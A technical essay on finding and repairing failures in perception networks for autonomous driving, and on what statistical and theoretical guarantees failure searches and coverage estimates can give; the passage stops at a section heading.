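Changing the mix of training examples can do harm. Suppose the training data contains 100 dark roadside shapes that look alike, of which 10 are pedestrians and 90 are bins. A well-calibrated detector gives each shape a 10% chance of being a pedestrian. If testers discard detections with a confidence below 25%, the detector misses all ten pedestrians. Engineers then add 40 more images of missed pedestrians and retrain it. Fifty of the 140 shapes are now pedestrians, so the confidence rises to 36%, and the detector finds every pedestrian but also reports every bin as a pedestrian.

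Retraining on the added pedestrians hasn't made the detector any better at telling pedestrians from bins. Missing fewer pedestrians may still justify more needless braking if a miss is much worse, but pedestrian recall alone would make the repair look perfect because it doesn't count false alarms. Adding bins to the training set along with the pedestrians would keep the proportions right and might teach the network the difference, if one is visible.

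In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) assume that any network will fail under some conditions, so people should decide which failures to reduce. For image classifiers, they trained a reinforcement learning program to choose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkening and changed colour saturation. The program found 109 failures in EfficientNetV2, the most accurate of the classifiers, while random search found 13.

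A person then looks at a plot of the failures and picks those that matter. For example, if a car will drive only in a tropical city, its engineers can ignore failures in snow and repair those in rain. The researchers fine-tuned the classifier, or trained it further, on the chosen failures. They changed only its last layer, in small steps, to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

When Sagar and colleagues searched again after retraining, they found fewer failures in all three classifiers, with the smallest reduction in EfficientNetV2. The chosen alteration now caused failures less often, but new, lower peaks appeared at other alterations. They warn that reducing one failure mode may increase another, and suggest repeating the process if the new peaks are unacceptable. Whoever decides that has to know how often each condition occurs in use, which the search doesn't measure.

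Another way to limit side effects is to mix the old and new networks. Li, Togo and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images*, edited photographs so that the main object stayed the same but its surroundings or other details changed, for example by moving a dog sled from snow to a lake. They fine-tuned the last layer of three classifiers on such images and then set its weights to

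θ = 0.7 · θ_old + 0.3 · θ_new

On a separate set of harder real photographs, retraining on the failures increased how often the right class was among a classifier's top five guesses. The average increase across four classes and three classifiers was about 3 points, compared with only about 0.2 for ordinary augmentation. One classifier, ResNet50, improved by 10.5 points on howler monkeys but not at all on dog sleds. Another, VGG16, got slightly worse at recognising skis in the original test photographs, from 69.5% to 68.1%.

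### Why repeated rounds can stall

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) provides a theoretical counterpart to the uneven scores in the car study. It analyses a process in which people repeatedly find a classifier's errors, add them to the data and train a new classifier. The theory generously assumes that people find all the errors, the labels are correct and a perfect classifier exists. Each new classifier has an error rate of at most ε on its own training mix, which consists of equal parts of the original data and each earlier classifier's errors.

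Three rounds are enough for a large gain, provided that the final answer is a majority vote of the three classifiers. If the original data matches the conditions of use, the argument goes as follows:

1. The first classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs.
2. The second trains on half original data and half errors of the first, so its error rate on each half is at most 2ε. It therefore repeats at most 2ε of the first one's errors, and both are wrong on at most 2ε · ε = 2ε² of all inputs.
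3. The third trains on three equal parts, so its error rate on each is at most 3ε. It shares at most 3ε · ε = 3ε² with the first and 3ε · 2ε = 6ε² with the second.
4. The vote is wrong only if at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error rate is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

With ε = 1%, this gives 0.11%, a ninth of the first classifier's limit. But Shirali and colleagues also proved that further rounds may not help much. In the worst case, the error rate remains at least ε²/8, regardless of the number of rounds or how the votes are weighted.

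A classifier can forget earlier corrections as rounds of retraining accumulate, because each set of old errors becomes a smaller part of the training data. If the data has 20 equal parts, each part is 5% of the total, so a classifier with an overall error rate of 5% could still get one entire set of old errors wrong.

To see whether this happens outside the worst case, the researchers simulated the process 100 times on small photographs. They used only those that a network of the same design had already classified correctly, so an error rate of zero was possible. The vote's error rate levelled off above zero, and runs that began well tended to stay ahead.

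Making each of the three steps its own three-round process reduces the error to the order of ε³, but it requires nine classifiers. Running even three detectors in a car would triple the computation. Engineers usually deploy only the latest network, which the guarantee for a majority vote doesn't cover. The theory keeps ε fixed, but a larger network or more data can reduce it in practice, so progress may continue after three rounds.

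Wrong labels make the problem worse, because a search for errors also collects mislabelled inputs, as with the boxes in KITTI. No classifier can learn random labels, and Shirali and colleagues proved that if the share of randomly labelled inputs exceeds ε, these inputs can come to make up a substantial part of the training data.

### Loops that generate their own training data

Recent projects automate the whole cycle. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this on the nuScenes driving dataset for a network that locates objects in three dimensions from six cameras.

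1. **Find weaknesses.** Score the detector on 150 validation scenes, pick the 75 worst, and note up to four object classes that it handles badly in each.
2. **Find similar scenes.** For each of the 75, select 16 training scenes with a similar layout and vehicle motion.
3. **Edit them.** A GPT-6 agent adds objects or changes the weather in the first front-camera image. Another model finds the drawn object in the picture, and the program fits a labelled box to it.
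4. **Make a video.** A generator turns the edited image into video from all six cameras.
5. **Retrain** on the real data and all the synthetic data so far, and return to step 1.

| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.8 |
| Real, plus regenerated copies of the training scenes | 0.94 | 41.9 |
| Real, plus one targeted round | 0.17 | 44.2 |
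| Real, plus three targeted rounds | 0.48 | 46.0 |

The first round added 4.4 points and the next two together added 1.8. The gain is impressive for so few frames, but targeting weaknesses may not explain all of it, because the targeted scenes also contain new bicycles, barriers and pedestrians, while the regenerated scenes contain the same objects as before. Yao and colleagues compared random with targeted selection only to see how the agent edited the scenes. It inserted objects in 34% of random cases and 97% of targeted ones. They report no detector scores for random selection, so adding rare objects to any scene might have worked nearly as well.

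The same 150 scenes were used to choose the weaknesses and to measure the improvement. The agent never edited those scenes, but it built training data to resemble the worst of them. Testing on a third set of scenes, not used in either step, would show how much of the gain carries over to new scenes.

Automatic editing can also produce wrong labels. In a variant where the agent planned all its edits at once and got no feedback, the program accepted 117 of 1,248 insertions even though the picture had not changed where the object should have been. In one case, it kept a box for a pedestrian who was never drawn. Training on such a picture would teach the detector to report people on an empty road. The main version shows the agent its rejected edits and lets it try again.

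Labels from another model have a similar weakness. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) fine-tuned the detector YOLOv8 on labels from SAM3, a large general-purpose image model. The detector then found many objects it had missed, and its boxes looked more like SAM3's than like its own earlier ones. It presumably also picked up some of SAM3's mistakes. The gains were largest in direct sunlight on residential streets, and every model did worst on unlit highways.

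*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related loop for networks that turn images and language directly into driving actions. The loop generates more training data for conditions in which the model fails more often, and updates the failure rates after every round. Three driving models got better at reacting to pedestrians who emerge from behind obstacles and at yielding at stop signs. One also improved in tests with a real vehicle.

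### Measuring a repair

A network with millions of weights can memorise the right answers for a few hundred images, so its success on the failures it trained on is weak evidence that it can handle the rest of the failure mode. Testers need failures that they kept out of training and that differ enough from the training images. If one video frame goes into training and the next into the test set, the network can pass by memorising the scene.

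Failures from a single search method can mislead in the same way. In the car study, retraining on counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling raised recall by 21 points on held-out counterexamples from the same method. Recall rose by only 2 to 4 points on counterexamples from the other three methods.

*TigAug* (2025) retrained traffic-light detectors on images altered in 12 ways. On test images altered in the same ways, the average precision of one detector, Faster R-CNN, rose by 115.5% on one dataset and 65.5% on another. This shows that the detector learned to handle the alterations, but photographs of the real conditions would be a better test of the repair. The study also tested the detectors on the unaltered images in the test set, which is necessary to see whether retraining made anything worse.

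Even with good held-back failures, a detector can seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a detector fails on 10% of inputs, and half of these failures depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting values of its weights. If engineers retrain it on the same data with different starting values, the new detector passes half of the old failures, which looks like a 50% repair. But it still fails on 10% of all inputs, because 5% that used to pass now fail. Some of the gain in the car study may have arisen this way, since all the counterexamples in the comparison were failures of the original detector.

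A sound protocol would therefore look something like this:

1. Before the search, set aside ordinary test data from the distribution expected in use. Don't use it to choose failures or to pick the best network.
2. Divide the failures into a training part and a test part, keeping frames from the same drive and nearly identical simulated scenes together. Recheck the labels of both parts.
3. Train several networks with the failures added, and several with the same number of ordinary new inputs added, using different random starting values.
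4. Compare them with the old network on the held-back failures, the failures from earlier rounds and the ordinary test data.
5. Search the new network from scratch with the same budget as before, preferably with a second search method as well.

The networks retrained on ordinary inputs in step 3 are the control group. If they pass nearly as many of the held-back failures as the networks retrained on failures, then training on failures contributed little to the improvement. The TaxiNet results suggest this might happen.

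Engineers can check whether a repair extends to the whole failure mode by leaving some kinds of cases out of the retraining data and testing the network on those. If a network misses cones in front of orange cars, they could retrain it on such images and then test it on cones in front of orange barriers. Passing would suggest that it has learned to distinguish cones from orange backgrounds, not just from orange cars.

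Comparing the original and retrained networks input by input on the ordinary test data reveals new failures that their overall scores alone would not. If b inputs changed from fail to pass and c changed from pass to fail, the net gain is b − c, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c). With 60 repairs and 40 new failures, the gain is 20 and the standard error is about 10, so the improvement is barely distinguishable from chance.

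The fresh search is necessary because the held-back failures were found in the old network and can't reveal weaknesses that retraining created. Any bound on the old network's failure rate also no longer applies after retraining. It is encouraging if the new search takes longer to find failures, but this is clearer evidence of improvement when the sampling is random, as in the car study. A guided search may take longer only because it is worse at finding the new network's failures.

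Disagreement about a repair can continue long after release. Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while children could be crossing. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) later reported that the US road safety regulator was reviewing whether the repair had been adequate, and that most of the incidents had happened after the update.

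That count doesn't show whether the update helped, because the period after the update was also longer. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. The update may not have involved retraining, and a better detector might not have prevented every incident. In January 2026, according to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, a Waymo car stopped and asked a remote human assistant whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on.

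## What coverage can be proved, and under which assumptions

Suppose engineers retrain a detector, search it again and find no failures. They would like to conclude that it is safe, or at least that the tests covered most of what could go wrong. How much they can conclude depends on how they define coverage and what they assume about the detector.

### Four kinds of coverage

Suppose an input space is divided into 1,000 equal cells, and a detector fails on either every input in a cell or none. It fails in 40 cells with dense fog and 10 cells with glare. In use, one input in a million falls in the failing fog cells and nine in a million fall in the failing glare cells. A search tests 200 cells and finds 32 of the failing fog cells but none of the failing glare cells.

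| Coverage of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 200 of 1,000 cells | 20% |
| Failure-region volume | 32 of 50 failing cells | 64% |
| Failure modes | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Failure probability | 0.8 of 10 in a million | 8% |

(The last row assumes the 40 fog cells are equally common.) The search found most of the failing cells but very little of the risk, because the few glare cells come up often on the road.

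Volume also depends on how testers describe the inputs. If they measure fog by visibility in metres instead of density, dense fog takes up a much smaller part of the range, and the 64% changes even though the detector and the roads are the same. Probability doesn't depend on this choice, but using it requires a good estimate of how often each condition occurs.

During a real search, testers can calculate only the coverage of inputs, because they don't know how many cells fail. Some papers also use "coverage" to mean something else. Parashar and colleagues, for example, use it to mean the spread of the failures found, which gives no estimate of what a search missed.

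### When a search finds nothing

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses what testers may conclude when a search uses up its budget without finding a failure. It notes that such searches are best-effort methods that do not guarantee failures are absent. Without assumptions about the system, no adaptive search can beat chance.

If exactly one of N equal cells fails, each cell is equally likely to be the one, and a passing test reveals nothing about which of the others fails, then a search with q tests finds the failure with probability at most q/N.

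1. Take a search that uses no random numbers. Its first test is fixed, and each later test depends only on the results so far.
2. Until the search hits the failing cell, every result is a pass, wherever that cell is. The search therefore works through the same list of cells in every case.
3. It finds the failure only if the failing cell is among the first q on the list. Those are at most q different cells, so the probability is at most q/N.
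4. A search that does use random numbers amounts to picking one such list at random. Each list succeeds with probability at most q/N, so the average does too.

If one of N cells fails and is equally likely to be any of them, testing q cells at random without repeats finds it with probability exactly q/N. With a million cells and 1,000 tests, that is 0.1%, and no surrogate can improve on it. If K cells fail in random places, the probability of finding at least one is at most Kq/N.

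A real search gets its advantage at the second step. If a near miss scores higher than a comfortable pass, the results depend on where the failing cell is, and the search can use them to choose where to test next. This works only if nearby inputs tend to have similar scores. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos et al., 2013) calls it "a hopeless endeavor" to map a region from few samples without any such assumption. Every guarantee for a failure search therefore needs an assumption about the system or about how testers choose the inputs.

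### A limit on how fast the score can change

The most direct assumption is that the failure score changes at a bounded rate:

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

Scale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, and let the distance |x − x′| be the largest difference in any single parameter. Testers try ten values of each parameter, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, in every combination. Every possible input x is then within 0.05 of some tested input xᵢ, so

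s(x) ≤ s(xᵢ) + 0.05L

If every test scores at or below τ − 0.05L, no input in the space can score above the failure threshold τ. This is the strongest guarantee available, since it covers every failure mode and does not require knowing how often each condition occurs.

The number of tests is 10^d for d parameters. Six parameters need a million tests, which take about 28 hours at ten tests a second. Fourteen parameters, the number in Dreossi and colleagues' road-scene generator, need 10^14 tests, which would take more than 300,000 years at the same rate.

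Testers also have to know L. The steepest change they have seen between two tests is only a lower bound on L. If the score runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, even a score of 0 on every grid test does not rule out a failure between grid points once L exceeds 10. For many perception scores no finite L exists, because the score jumps when a box's confidence drops below the cut-off. A tiny change to the image can also greatly alter a deep network's output, as when one-pixel shifts changed braking decisions in the study by Cong and colleagues.

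Starting conditions further complicate coverage for a moving vehicle. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that passing a test from one starting state doesn't guarantee a pass from the states the vehicle visits later. A car may complete a drive through a bend at 60 kilometres an hour, yet fail a test that starts in that bend at that speed, perhaps because its tracker has had no time to build a history. The paper concludes that autopilots must be designed to be testable before coverage can mean much.

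Pedrielli and colleagues try to reduce the number of tests by using small boxes only where needed. Their algorithm starts with the whole input space as one box and fits a Gaussian process to the test scores inside it. If the plausible range of scores lies entirely on the passing or the failing side, the algorithm classifies the box; otherwise, it splits the box into smaller ones. Later tests can reopen a classified box. The algorithm estimates the failure region's volume by adding up the volumes of the failing boxes, and the paper derives probabilistic bounds on how much volume is misclassified.

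Because each box has its own surrogate, the method handles jumps better than a single Gaussian process would. It can also evaluate tests that another search has already chosen. But the classification still relies on the local surrogates. The algorithm divides one budget of further tests among all the classified boxes according to each box's predicted chance of failure, so if a surrogate wrongly rates its box as very safe, that box gets few tests that could reveal the error. The volume equals the failure probability only if all inputs are equally likely.

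### Random tests and the rule of three

Random testing needs no assumption about the score at all. If the failure rate is P, the probability that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After n tests without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, and say it works for more than 30 patients. For a detector, 10,000 random images without a failure give a limit of 0.03%. One failure in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

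The rule works as well for a million parameters as for one, but it bounds only the probability of failure. It gives no information about where the remaining failures are or how many modes they form. To show that a detector fails less than once in a million inputs, testers need three million tests without a failure.

The tests must also be independent draws from the conditions of use. If 10,000 frames come from 100 drives and the frames within a drive are nearly identical, the evidence is closer to 100 tests, which give a limit of 3%. Testers also have to count every batch they run. A detector with a failure rate of exactly 3/n gets through a batch of n tests without a failure 5% of the time, but if testers run 20 batches and report only a clean one, they have a 64% chance of having one to report.

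The rule of three doesn't apply to adaptively chosen tests, because it requires each test to have a probability P of revealing a failure. Suppose a detector fails when the sun is between 38 and 42 degrees above the horizon, as it is in one fifteenth of the inputs in use, and a misleading surrogate steers the search away from those angles. After 1,000 passes, the rule would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, while the true rate is 6.7%.

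When a search aimed at failures finds none, it provides at least as strong evidence as the same number of random tests if, after any run of passes, its next test is still at least as likely to fail as a random one. The bound (1 − P)ⁿ then holds for the search as well. But to check this condition, testers would have to know where the undiscovered failures are.

A simple solution is to run some random tests alongside the search and apply the rule only to those. ATLAS already sets aside 112 of its 650 tests this way. If all 112 passed, the upper limit on the failure region's volume would be 2.7% of the input space, because ATLAS draws these tests evenly from that space. For a limit on the failure rate in use, testers would have to draw the random tests from the conditions of use.

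### How importance sampling hides a missing mode

Three million tests are often too many to run, so testers use importance sampling. The resulting confidence interval can be badly wrong if the sampler misses a failure mode.

Take the fog and glare failures again, with probabilities of 1 and 9 in a million. Suppose an earlier search found only the fog, so testers build a sampler that draws a failing fog input half the time and never draws a failing glare input. Each fog failure then has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 2 in a million. In 10,000 tests the sampler produces about 5,000 failures, and the estimate is

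5,000 × 0.000002 / 10,000 = 1 in a million

The standard error is 1% of the estimate, so the 95% interval runs from 0.98 to 1.02 in a million, but the true rate is 10 in a million. More tests would narrow the interval without moving it towards the true rate.

Giving the glare failures a tiny probability makes the estimate correct on average over many experiments, but this hardly helps testers, who run only one. If the sampler draws a glare failure with probability 1 in 100 million, each one drawn has a weight of 900. About 9,999 out of 10,000 such experiments would contain no glare failure and would still give an estimated failure rate of 1 in a million. The remaining one would give an estimate of 9%.

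Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, give an example with a single disturbance that follows a standard bell curve. The system fails if the disturbance is above 4 or below −3.6, and the sampler draws from a bell curve centred on 4. It will almost never draw a value below −3.6, so it gives an estimate of about 32 failures in a million, when the true rate is about 191. They prove that in such cases the error calculated from the samples very probably looks acceptable even though the true relative error is very large.

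Two standard methods also underestimated the failure probability on a two-dimensional problem with two important failure regions. A cross-entropy sampler limited to one bell curve gave about half the true probability, often with a reported relative error below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which repeatedly copies and varies the runs closest to failure, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy sampler with two bell curves did well, but testers who don't know how many failure regions there are wouldn't know to use two.

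### A certificate that errs on the safe side

Arief and colleagues address this by estimating an upper limit on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. They assume that making a disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. Under this assumption, a detector that passes at fog level 0.6 and rain level 0.4 also passes at every combination with no more fog and no more rain, so each passing test rules out failures in a whole box of inputs.

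1. Collect passing and failing tests with any search method.
2. Join the boxes cleared by the passing tests. Under the assumption, every failure lies outside them.
3. Train a neural network to separate passes from failures, and move its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the cleared boxes. It may now label some safe inputs as failures, but never the reverse.
4. Find the most likely point in each part of the region labelled as failing, and build a sampler with one bell curve around each of these points.
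5. Use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region.

The region in step 5 contains the true failure region, so its probability is an upper limit. The calculation needs no further runs of the tested system, because the network supplies the labels. With P̂ for the resulting estimate, the certificate is

Pr[P̂ < (1 − ε) · P] ≤ δ

With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, for example, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 10% below the true rate. The number of samples grows with a power of log(1/P), not with 1/P. When P falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, log(1/P) only doubles. A poorly trained network loosens the limit but doesn't invalidate it.

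Arief and colleagues simulated one car following another, with 15 random accelerations of the leading car determining whether a crash occurred. They report that about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds were enough to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. Using the cleared boxes without the neural network also gave valid limits, but these were much looser because the boxes' jagged edges created 5,644 sampling points instead of 42.

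The trailing car in that test used a simple driver model and no perception. For a perception system, the assumption is much harder to defend. For example, more cloud turned some of TaxiNet's failures into passes because it made the plane's shadow fainter. The method also assumes that disturbances follow bell curves, though Arief and colleagues expect mixtures of bell curves would work. Arief, Bai and colleagues develop the same kind of certificate at greater length in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021).

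### Sorting inputs with a Gaussian process

Other guarantees allow testers to choose every input adaptively. Gotovos and colleagues start from a finite list D of inputs and assume that the score is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. For each input, their algorithm keeps an interval of plausible scores, μ ± √β · σ, which can only shrink as the tests go on. It sorts an input as failing or passing once the interval lies on one side of the threshold, give or take a tolerance ε, and next tests the input whose interval extends furthest to both sides. The width comes from

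β = 2 · log(|D| · π² · t² / (6δ))

where |D| is the number of inputs on the list and t is the number of the test. The theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm sorts every input on the list correctly, except possibly those with scores within ε of the threshold.

The intervals are wide because they must hold for all inputs and all rounds at once. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 5%, the factor √β is 6.6 at the hundredth test. The usual straddle rule is nearly the same algorithm with a fixed factor of 1.96, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

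A wrong kernel is a more serious problem. In the earlier example, where the search missed failures at a sun height of about 40 degrees, a length scale of 100 degrees gave μ = −1.99 and σ = 0.32 at that height. If the list contains every whole degree from 0 to 60, √β is about 4.9 at the tenth test, so the upper end of the interval at 40 degrees is −0.43. The algorithm therefore classifies this input as passing and never reconsiders it. The theorem is still correct, because it covers only scores that come from the assumed Gaussian process. Its 95% guarantee doesn't account for the risk that testers chose the wrong kernel or estimated it from too few tests.

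Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) removes the need for a list of candidate points, which has to be very dense to represent a continuous space well. According to *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* (2026), other researchers have proved nearly optimal limits on the number of tests. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) give a guarantee about exploration that holds even if the assumed Gaussian process is wrong. However, the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the number of tests grows without limit, so testers can't use it to determine whether 1,000 tests are enough.

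### Finding every failure in a pool

In *Active Covering*, Jiang and Rostamizadeh study how many labels it takes to find every positive example in a pool of recorded images. In failure testing, a positive would be an image on which the detector fails. Their algorithm first labels m random images, then repeatedly labels the remaining image closest to any positive found so far.

The guarantee doesn't need a surrogate, but it assumes that positives form a finite number of clusters, that no part of a cluster is extremely thin or sparsely populated, and that negatives aren't packed arbitrarily densely anywhere. The random images must also include at least one positive from every cluster, so the theorem states how many random images, m, are needed. Suppose 1% of the images are failures, and the smaller of two clusters contains a tenth of those. The theorem then requires about 88,000 random labels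 for 95% confidence. A direct calculation gives only about 3,000, so the theorem's formula is very conservative, but even 3,000 may be more than testers can label.

After that, the number of extra labels depends on the number of dimensions D in which the algorithm measures distance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm labels about n^((D−1)/D) more images from a pool of n than a search given the clusters' boundaries from the start. For a pool of a million, this is 1,000 extra labels in two dimensions and about 250,000 in ten. Labelling at random can take a large part of the pool to find all the positives. Jiang and Rostamizadeh note that methods like theirs can adapt to the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, so D may be smaller than the number of values that describe each image. The algorithm beat the alternatives on several image datasets, but the task was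 to find images of a given class rather than a detector's failures.

The theorem bounds the number of labels needed to find every positive, but the algorithm has no test for whether it has found them all. Jiang and Rostamizadeh suggest stopping when there are enough positives or the budget runs out. If the first m images contain no glare failure, the search will keep labelling images near the fog failures, and its results won't show that the glare cluster is missing.

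### Choosing tests adaptively without trusting a Gaussian process

In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) guarantee the accuracy of a learned model even though an algorithm chose its training examples. They simulated a drone that has to overtake another drone and fly through a gate. The model predicts from the starting state whether the drone will succeed, and a simulated flight shows whether it does.

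1. Draw a pool of at least 4,000 random starting states, without simulating them, and simulate about 100 other random states as a calibration set.
2. Estimate how likely the model is to be wrong at each state in the pool, for example by how close the state is to the predicted border between success and failure.
3. Compare such estimates with the model's real errors on the calibration set, and raise them all by enough to cover the real error in all but a small share α of cases. This technique is called conformal prediction.
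4. Simulate the state with the highest corrected estimate, retrain the model on all the states chosen so far, and return to step 2. Stop when every remaining estimate is below a threshold.

With confidence 1 − β − δ, the final model is wrong on at most a share

ε̄ + α + ε_α

of new random states. (Here β is the small probability that the calibration set is misleading, not the interval factor above.) The term ε_α allows for the limited size of the calibration set, and ε̄ is the price of choosing adaptively. The model depends only on the few states that the algorithm chose. Thousands of others were available at every step, and it chose none of them. If it would often have chosen a new random state, it would probably have chosen more of those thousands too, so they serve as evidence even though nobody simulated them.

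The bound was 0.099 with two varying parameters and 0.212 with four. α and ε_α together contributed 0.08 and 0.20 of these totals, so adaptive choice itself added only one or two percentage points. Random choice needed about as many tests for a similar bound, though choosing states near the border usually gave a more accurate model.

For the theorem to apply rigorously, the calibration set should be independent of the model. However, the researchers used the same set throughout, and its corrections influenced which states the model learned from. They argue that this dependence is weak, and their experiments support this. They also excluded runs that needed more than 70 rounds.

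The bound concerns the surrogate's errors, not the tested system's failures. If a system fails on 5% of states and the model predicts success everywhere, the model is wrong on 5% of states, well within a bound of 9.9%, yet it has missed every failure. Testers can convert one into the other with

P(failure) ≤ P(model predicts failure) + P(model is wrong)

If the model predicts failure on 2% of states, the failure rate is at most 11.9%. This bound is much too loose to be useful for rare failures. With no model, 112 random tests without a failure would give a bound of 2.7%. The states were also sampled uniformly from the state space, so the 11.9% figure doesn't describe the failure rate in deployment.

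### Conformal limits on a failure probability

Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C²*, estimate the failure probability directly. They draw 10,000 random inputs from the conditions of use and fit a Gaussian process to a small number of tests. They leave out one test at a time, predict its result from the rest, and use the sizes of these errors to set an interval around the prediction for each of the 10,000 inputs. The lower limit on the failure probability is the share of inputs whose whole interval lies on the failing side of the threshold. The upper limit also includes the undecided inputs, whose intervals contain the threshold. They next test the undecided input with the widest interval, and stop when the two limits are within 0.001 of each other.

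Theory guarantees that intervals with a nominal level of 90% contain the true score at least 80% of the time, or 90% for a more cautious version. This requires the tests to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Choosing tests adaptively breaks this condition, as the researchers acknowledge, so they measured how often the intervals contained the true score on four mathematical benchmarks with known answers. The standard intervals did so between 74% and 99.8% of the time, falling below the guaranteed 80% on two benchmarks, and the cautious ones between 89% and 97%.

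Even valid intervals wouldn't prove that the limits on the failure probability are correct. At a level of 90%, the intervals for 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs could be wrong. In one benchmark the failure probability was 0.00223, so only about 22 of the inputs would be expected to fail, and all of them could be among the 1,000. The limits also don't include the sampling error from drawing only 10,000 inputs. With 22 expected failures, the relative standard error from sampling is about 21%.

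The conformal versions gave good estimates. On a function with many separate failure regions, they came within 0.7% of the true value after 525 and 541 tests. An older method, which stops once every input's predicted score is at least two standard deviations from the threshold, stopped on the same function after a median of 409 tests with an estimate 25.7% too low. The surrogate had made wrong predictions with low uncertainty in regions that the search had never visited. When the failure region was connected, the older method was accurate to within 1.7%. A surrogate's low uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that no failures remain to be found if there may be several separate failure regions.

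### What the guarantees apply to

| Approach | Main assumption | What it covers | Directly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even grid | Known limit on how fast the score changes | Every input | Tested system |
| Part-X boxes | Accurate Gaussian process in each box | Failure-region volume | Surrogate |
| Random tests | Independent draws from the conditions of use | Failure probability | Tested system |
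| One-sided importance sampling | More extreme disturbances never help | Upper limit on failure probability | Tested system |
| Gaussian process sorting | Score drawn from a known Gaussian process | Failure region within a list of inputs | Tested system |
| Active covering | No thin or sparse failure clusters, and a large enough first sample | All failures in the pool, but without a signal to stop | Tested system |
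| Approximate Pick-to-Learn | Random pool and independent calibration set | Share of inputs predicted wrongly | Surrogate |
| Conformal intervals | Exchangeable tests | Share of intervals that contain the true score | Surrogate |

All of these guarantees cover only inputs that the simulator can generate or the pool contains, and they apply only to the exact network tested. Even a small change to the weights from retraining voids them. Testers can reuse a set of random inputs by running the new network on all of them, as long as nobody used those inputs or their results for retraining. If engineers learn only whether each version passed the whole set, and try up to ten versions, the upper limit on the failure rate of the first one to pass rises from 3/n to about 5.3/n. Once they use individual failures to repair the network, they need a new set.

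## Estimating what the search has missed

The proofs depend on assumptions that testers can rarely check. Another approach is to use the failures a search has found to estimate what it has missed. Ecologists do something similar when they net butterflies. They have probably missed few species if nearly every species they caught turned up many times, but more if many turned up only once.

### Modes seen only once

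Suppose testers draw n failures at random from those that occur in use and sort them into failure modes. If f₁ modes appear exactly once, the chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen mode is about

U ≈ f₁ / n

The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next failure will belong to an unseen mode by dividing the number of modes seen once by the total number of failures. With 200 failures and 8 modes seen once, the estimate is 8/200, or 4%.

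This works because the failures were drawn at random, so each of the 200 was equally likely to come last. The last failure would have revealed a new mode only if no other failure shared its mode, which is true of 8 of the 200. The chance that the last draw revealed a new mode was therefore about 4%, and the chance for the next draw is nearly the same.

The estimate is fairly rough with so few failures. Its standard error is about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of modes that appear exactly twice. With f₂ = 5 this is 2.1%, so the true value could plausibly be from near zero to 8%.

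The 4% is a share of the failure probability, not of the modes. If the detector fails on one input in 10,000, the unseen modes together cause about four failures in a million inputs, but there could be one such mode or a thousand. Ecologists often use f₁²/(2f₂) as a lower estimate of the number of unseen species, which here gives 6.4. Another 200 random failures would reduce the unseen share to about 1.1% if 6.4 modes shared the 4% equally, but would barely reduce it if thousands did.

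The estimate also depends on how testers group the failures. On the benchmark that three experts sorted into 21 groups, HiBug2 produced 3,666 groups. With groups that small, most of those in a sample of 200 would probably appear only once, and the estimate for the same detector would be close to 100%.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests ordinary software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input belongs to one or more "species", such as the parts of the code it runs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate is useful even if no input has exposed an error. An error would then be a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes one is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species. If 20 species have appeared once in a million inputs, the chance of a new species is about 20 in a million.

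If a detector hasn't failed in n random tests, the rule of three gives an upper confidence limit of 3/n on its failure rate. This is usually smaller than the Good-Turing estimate, f₁/n, because 3/n is smaller whenever more than three species have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful to testers who have already found failures and want to know whether they have seen most of the kinds that matter.

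### What an adaptive search does to the estimate

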